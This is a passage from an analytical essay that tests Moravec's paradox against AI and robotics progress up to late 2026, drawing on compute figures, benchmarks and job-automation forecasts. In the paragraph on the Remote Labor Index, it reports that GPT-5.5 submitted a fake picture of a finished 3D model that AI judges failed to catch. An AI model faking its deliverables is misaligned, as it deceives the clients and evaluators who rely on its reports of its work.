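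The amount of computing fits the paradox less well. ResNet-152, Carlsmith's example of a network that labels photographs, would need 10^11 FLOP a second to process ten images a second, the retina's rate. That is a hundred times Moravec's figure for the retina but only a thirtieth of Deep Blue's speed. Training ResNet-152 took far less computing than training GPT-3, an early language model that could write fluent paragraphs. The table compares both with the other systems. The walking figure is calculated from the hardware that Seo and colleagues used, the ResNet-152 figure is Carlsmith's, and the rest are Epoch AI's.

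| System | What it learned | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid controller, 2025 | Walking at a commanded speed | up to 10^17 |
| ResNet-152 | Labelling photographs | 10^19 |
| OpenAI's robot hand, 2019 | Manipulating a Rubik's cube | 8.6 × 10^20 |
| π0.5, 2025 | Household manipulation, with partial success | 6.1 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Writing text | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Writing, mathematics and programming | 5.0 × 10^26 |

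The systems differ in how close they come to human performance and in how much else they can do, so the table can't be used to rank the skills themselves. But old skills don't always need more training compute, since walking and object recognition are at the top of the table.

Seeing also involves more than labelling photographs. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images, on 388 questions that depend as little as possible on language. The model must spot small differences, follow a line through a tangle, picture a solid shape from another side or continue a pattern. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, answered 49.7% correctly, against 94.1% for adults, and in a pilot study it scored about 20% below six-year-olds. On connecting the ends of tangled lines, it scored 13% and GPT-5.2 scored 32%, while people scored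 almost 90%. Yet the same Gemini model scores 92.8% on a set of college-level questions with pictures. *KidVis* (2026) uses ten kinds of task that children have usually mastered by six or seven, and links the models' difficulties to Moravec's paradox.

Both tests appeared in January 2026, and the models they covered are now several generations old. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model has to draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. Gemini 4 Carbon now matches people on this test, scoring 0.586, where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. This is a reason not to treat the January scores as current, but it doesn't show that newer models would pass the children's tests, because small children don't draw floor plans.

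The children's tests are weaker evidence about evolution than they seem, because a skill that appears early in childhood need not have evolved early. Chen and colleagues took some of their task types from textbooks for children under 12. Following a printed line through a tangle surely draws on older abilities, but no animal's survival depended on it. A six-year-old has also had six years of practice at looking. Some of the models' trouble may come from having to answer in words, since programs that answered by drawing on the picture showed promise at following lines.

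### Scarce data

Simulators could provide walking practice and the web could provide photographs, but neither source is good enough for training robots to use their hands. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024), a review of 327 papers, describes the usual alternative, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while the system records every movement. Each hour of this data takes an hour of somebody's time, and one robot can produce at most 24 hours of it a day. Epoch AI also attributes the small size of manipulation models to scarce data, based on correspondence with robotics experts and public commentary.

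If data are the bottleneck, more data should help a great deal, and there is some evidence that they do. Researchers often find that a model's error falls as a power of the amount of data:

error = (A / D)^α

Here D is the amount of data, A is a constant and α measures how quickly the error falls. For language models α is about 0.076, so ten times as much data cuts the error by about 16%. One robot study that Sartor and Thompson cite found α values from 0.446 to 0.844 when researchers added new objects and surroundings to the training data. At those values, a tenfold increase cuts the error by between 64% and 86%. However, one error is in predicting text and the other is in doing a task, and a field with little data may improve faster just because early gains are easier. There is much less evidence on adding computing, as only one of the 327 papers measured it.

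The most direct experiment is Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). It used household tasks that Benjie Holson had proposed as a challenge for robots, with bronze, silver and gold levels in five categories. The company took its latest model, already trained on a large and varied collection of robot data, and trained it further on each task, using under nine hours of new recordings for most of them. The robots used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich, washed a greasy pan and turned a sock inside out. On average, they succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. They completed the gold-level task in three of the five categories. The gripper was the obstacle in the other two, because it was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool.

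For comparison, the company gave the same further training to a model that had learned from images and text but not from robots. It never completed a task and on average got 9% of the way through. General knowledge of the world and a few hours of practice were therefore not enough without earlier experience of other physical tasks.

Physical Intelligence sells this approach, and it ran and scored the trials itself. Holson chose the tasks, which reduces the risk of bias somewhat because the company couldn't pick ones its robots already did well. The comparison also can't separate the effect of data from that of computing, since pretraining on robot data adds both. An experiment that held the data fixed and varied the computing could separate them.

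The company concludes that Moravec's paradox is really about sparse data. People don't post instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everyone can already do it and nobody can put it into words, so the text that language models learn from contains little about such skills. The company also gives evolution a role, saying that our ancestors' daily physical challenges tuned our minds for handling objects.

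Whether data is scarce also depends on how much a learner needs. Eight hours of recordings is a lot by human standards for learning to turn a sock inside out, and inherited wiring may be one reason people need less. But in the cases here, the supply of practice data predicts what is hard for machines better than a skill's age does. Walking is ancient, but it is easy to simulate and took minutes to train. Keys are only a few thousand years old, but a robot needed a large stock of earlier physical experience before it could learn to use one.

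## Forecasts of which work is automated first, and the record to 2026

### Moravec's timetable for robots

In 1991 Moravec published a timetable in which robots would gain abilities in roughly the order that animals had. The first generation, due between 2000 and 2010, would run on a billion operations a second, which he compared to a reptile's brain power. These robots would climb stairs, handle most objects and do jobs such as cleaning bathrooms, tuning up a particular make of car or cooking a gourmet meal. Robots of the 2010s would learn from their mistakes. If one kept banging its elbow while chopping beef, a "pain" program would make it less likely to use that arm. Robots of the 2020s would practise each task in simulation before attempting it. In the 2030s engineers would combine such robots with reasoning programs. The rest of the AI industry would have been improving these programs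 separately, and by then they would be far better than people at reasoning.

Computers reached the expected speed on time, but robots fell behind the forecast. According to Moravec, individual AI programs had about 500 MIPS to run on by 1998, and the figure was doubling every year, so they would reach a billion operations a second in about a year. He had expected that speed to be enough for a robot to find its way around, locate objects and control its arms. Yet no robot on sale in 2010 could clean a bathroom or cook a meal. Either his estimate was too low or robots lacked something besides computing speed.

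A more modest forecast was more accurate. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) suggested that the first mass-market home robot might be a small vacuum cleaner that mapped the home, planned its own routes, recharged itself and emptied its own dustbag. Shops now sell vacuum cleaners that do all of this.

The stages have also come in a different order from the one Moravec forecast. He expected robots to do housework first and then improve through learning and simulated practice. Instead, robots practised walking in simulation before any could do much housework, and engineers are now using learning to give them the skills he expected the first generation to have.

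### Conversation came before housework

In 1998 Moravec compared advancing computer performance to water flooding a landscape of human abilities. He put social interaction on the peaks, which he expected the water to cover by about 2048. He thought machines would not be able to "interact as intelligently as any human on any subject" until then.

Two years later Moravec predicted that "comprehensive verbal common sense" would continue to elude reasoning programs. He thought these programs were good at steps that people can consciously explain, but that most human thinking happens below that level. One of his examples of such a program was Cyc, Doug Lenat's project to write down common sense as statements a computer could use. Moravec expected human-level intelligence to come mainly from robots that first learned to perceive and move, with reasoning added last.

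Language models acquired much verbal common sense without being robots. In 2025 Erdil and Barnett remarked that models know much more about the world than most people do. A current model would not prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, which was Moravec's example of an error a program without common sense might make. Models can also hold a conversation on almost any subject, more than twenty years before Moravec's flood of automation was due to reach the peaks of human ability. Robots still have trouble handling shirts.

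One could defend the 2000 forecast on the grounds that it was about programs built from explicit rules, and a language model isn't one. Moravec described successful speech and vision programs as weighing thousands or millions of hypotheses against the data, and a language model is more like those programs than like Cyc. This defense works for the forecast's wording but not for the expectation behind it, that machines would have to perceive and move before they could understand. His placing of social interaction is easier to defend, because social interaction includes reading faces and judging when to keep quiet, and typed conversation tests little of that.

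Language is young in evolutionary terms, so a strict version of the age argument would have predicted that conversation would be automated earlier. Erdil did place it earlier, but he was explaining a result that was already well known, two years after ChatGPT's release.

A further problem with the image is that theorem proving, which Moravec placed in the foothills, ranges from student exercises to the most famous open problems, so it can't have a single height. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. But AI did not solve the most famous open problems until 2026, long after programs had learned to recognise objects and hold conversations.

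The psychologist Steven Pinker applied the paradox to jobs in *The Language Instinct* (1994). He expected intelligent machines to threaten stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, and thought gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades. Gardeners and cooks have been safe for three decades. Receptionists now look like the exception, because much of their work is conversation. But for most of that time machines didn't replace stock analysts either, so until recently there was little evidence that Pinker had the order right.

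### Erdil's list of jobs

Erdil published a more detailed list in December 2024. He expected AI to take over these kinds of work relatively early:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and scientific research, including AI research
- software engineering
- writing novels, composing music and making digital art
- large parts of senior management that people can do remotely, although he expected AI to make managers more productive rather than replace them

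He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later, because it needs dexterity. He did not include teachers and pharmacists in this group, although they usually work in person, because he thought their jobs required no complex perception or movement.

Mathematics has gone as Erdil predicted. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, which shows that speeds can become infinite under a smooth outside force. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force. Terence Tao described their proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced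 Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). Erdil was right about the order but too cautious about the speed. He told Barnett that in 2023 he had expected models to take perhaps twice as long as they did to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The best-known measure for software is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

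These tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and notes that models do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's internal use of AI and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. Software still belongs near the top of Erdil's list, but a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do three days of an engineer's ordinary work.

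The evidence on digital art is more mixed. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real projects from the freelance site Upwork, including 3D modelling, graphic design, animation, audio production and web applications. Half the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Human judges compare each result with a professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

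That is very fast progress, but AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem while agents were still failing most of these freelance projects. Erdil's argument treats both kinds of work as young skills and doesn't explain this gap. The gap may be partly because many of the projects require good visual judgment. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of the finished object, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. AI judges were poor at this kind of checking and overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

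Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the two best models scored 65% on average by the standards Epoch AI applies to people. In an earlier trial by their colleague Anson Ho, AI had failed every task.

Two years after Erdil's essay, his order looks broadly right. But chatbots and coding assistants were already in wide use in December 2024, and plumbing robots were not, so a forecaster who extended existing trends would have produced much the same list without mentioning evolution.

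### Agency and the date for remote work

Erdil was much more cautious about when AI would take over whole jobs. One reason he gave in his 2025 podcast with Barnett was slow progress in common sense and in agency, meaning the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when circumstances change. He thought evolution had probably optimised both heavily.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, with about a 30% chance of it happening within ten. In the podcast he had said about 30 years. He began the essay by asking when the annual revenue of the chip maker NVIDIA would match the world's annual wages for work that people can do remotely, which he put at about $20 trillion. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at its average past rate, that would take seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow, as it did for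 internet companies after 2000, so he forecast a later date.

A second calculation used computing. Erdil assumed that AI would at first need at least as much computing as the brains of the people it replaced. On current trends, a dollar would buy 3 × 10^20 FLOP in 20 years, and he allowed for spending of $10 trillion a year:

3 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar × 10^13 dollars a year = 3 × 10^33 FLOP a year ≈ 10^26 FLOP a second

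That is about ten times his estimate for all human brains together, at 10^15 FLOP a second each.

Erdil assumed, on the basis of Moravec's paradox, that AI would have no great advantage over the brain in efficiency. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, he wrote, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the research tasks that AI agents were starting to do. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on work for which evolution had prepared people better. This fits METR's observation that agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete. However, speed is only an indirect measure of how much computing a task takes, since a company can make an agent faster by using more chips.

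It is too early to judge the 20-year date, but Erdil's claim that agency improves slowly now looks wrong. An agent has to carry out a long plan and correct its own mistakes to finish a 27-hour programming task or a freelance animation, and Erdil said those abilities were lagging.

Judgement has improved less. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Remote work can't be fully automated until the last few skills are, so Erdil could be wrong about agency in general and still be right that those skills will take years.

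### Robots and driverless cars

The forecasts about physical work have held up better. Newman (2026) wrote in September, in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, that almost all visible AI progress was in work done inside a computer, while robots were mostly confined to test facilities and demonstration videos. A video may show the one success in a hundred attempts. The first obstacle Newman lists is the hand. A human hand can bend in roughly two dozen ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands can bend in as many ways, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but those sensors can't yet withstand heavy use. This is a materials and manufacturing problem that more computing would not directly solve.

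Progress has still surprised people in the field. Benjie Holson, a roboticist at Robust AI, published his 15 household challenges in September 2025. He expected robots to complete the easiest in a month or two and the hardest in a year to a year and a half. Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of the 15 within months. Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had thought that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The company instead trained its model on more demonstrations and put cameras on the robot's wrists, so that the model could estimate force from how the bread squashed or the rubber fingers bent.

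Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He still expects them to take several years because a robot that succeeds once may fail with a different sock or under different lighting, and each step towards generality seems to need about ten times as much data. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* he set harder challenges, including separating an egg yolk and putting a cover on a duvet, and a robot may take ten times as long as a person to do them. Several of the original tasks were still unclaimed, including going through a self-closing door with a lever handle.

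Driving shows that a product can come many years after a demonstration. Waymo's cars were on public roads in 2009, but Holson could not buy a ride in one until 2024. Narayanan now considers self-driving cars much safer than human drivers. Self-driving cars are the clearest case of machines doing paid work that depends on seeing and moving. But a car succeeds largely by not touching anything, so its success is little evidence about work that involves handling objects, such as plumbing.

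METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) allows a rough comparison of rates of progress. The time horizon for mathematics, science questions and programming was doubling every two to six months. For Tesla's self-driving system, METR used a different measure, based on the time between failures, which doubled about every 20 months. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in that time. METR cautioned that its data for individual domains were noisy, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

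One result in the same comparison fits the paradox less well. Models' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating websites and desktop programs than for mathematics or programming. Inaccurate mouse clicks explain part of the gap, since they caused 75% of the failures examined on one test. But models did about as badly on another test that supplied the web page as text, where they didn't need to see the screen.

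### Counting only the surprising tasks

All these forecasts concern jobs and skills that somebody chose to write about. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan sorts tasks into a two-by-two grid to show why that matters:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Identifying hit songs, deciphering lost scripts |

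Researchers find football interesting because people show that it is possible, and web search interesting because it is useful. They have neither reason to be interested in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. The Remote Labor Index is closer to a representative sample than most benchmarks because its projects come from a real market. But they are all computer work, so the index can't be used to compare reasoning with manual skill.

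One of Narayanan's examples of hard reasoning was NP-complete problems, a large family of puzzles for which no known method stays fast as the puzzle grows. He wrote that there are strong mathematical reasons to think they will be hard for AI forever. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted one conjecture about their difficulty, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The conjecture held that a logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. The refutation weakens Narayanan's example but does not prove it wrong, because whether any method can solve such puzzles quickly is still an open question.

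He also described reasoning that could replace human experts in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, as very much unsolved. The Navier–Stokes proofs don't refute this, because mathematics has fixed rules and a computer can check a proof. METR's failed attempt to get useful test designs supports his view. Epoch AI's 65% result is evidence against it to some extent, since those tasks came from a working research organisation.

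### Age against its rivals

Besides evolutionary age, the three main predictors of which work is automated first are checkable answers (which Narayanan stressed), plentiful data and good simulators. Checkable answers and simulators both help a program practise millions of times and score itself. Cases where the predictors give different forecasts are useful for comparing them.

| Task | Age of the main abilities | Recorded examples | Can a program score its own practice? | Position in late 2026 |
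|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Recent | Limited at research level | Yes, with a proof checker | Famous open problems solved |
| Designing tests of AI | Recent | Few | No | None useful to METR's staff |
| Conversation | Recent | Plentiful | Only in part | Fluent on most subjects |
| Walking | Old | Few | Yes, in simulation | Works on real robots |
| Household handling | Old | Few | Rarely | Mostly demonstrations |
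| Driving | Old, applied to a new task | Plentiful | In part | Paid rides |

A skill's evolutionary age can't predict whether proving theorems or designing tests will be automated first, since natural selection worked on neither. Proofs, however, can be checked by software, and no similar tool exists for test designs. Age also predicts the wrong order for walking and handling household objects, while the supply of good simulators predicts the right one. Conversation shows that a system can learn without practice it scores itself if it has enough recorded examples.

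Driving is the strongest evidence that a skill's evolutionary age predicts its difficulty. It improved more slowly than any other domain METR compared, even though Tesla can collect recordings from a very large number of cars. If the quantity of data set the pace, progress should have been rapid. The need for reliability explains why paid rides took so long to arrive, but not why the time between failures grew so slowly. A defender of the data explanation could answer that most of the recordings show uneventful driving, and few show the dangerous moments a car most needs to learn from. That may well be true, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because almost any slow field can turn out to lack the right kind of data.
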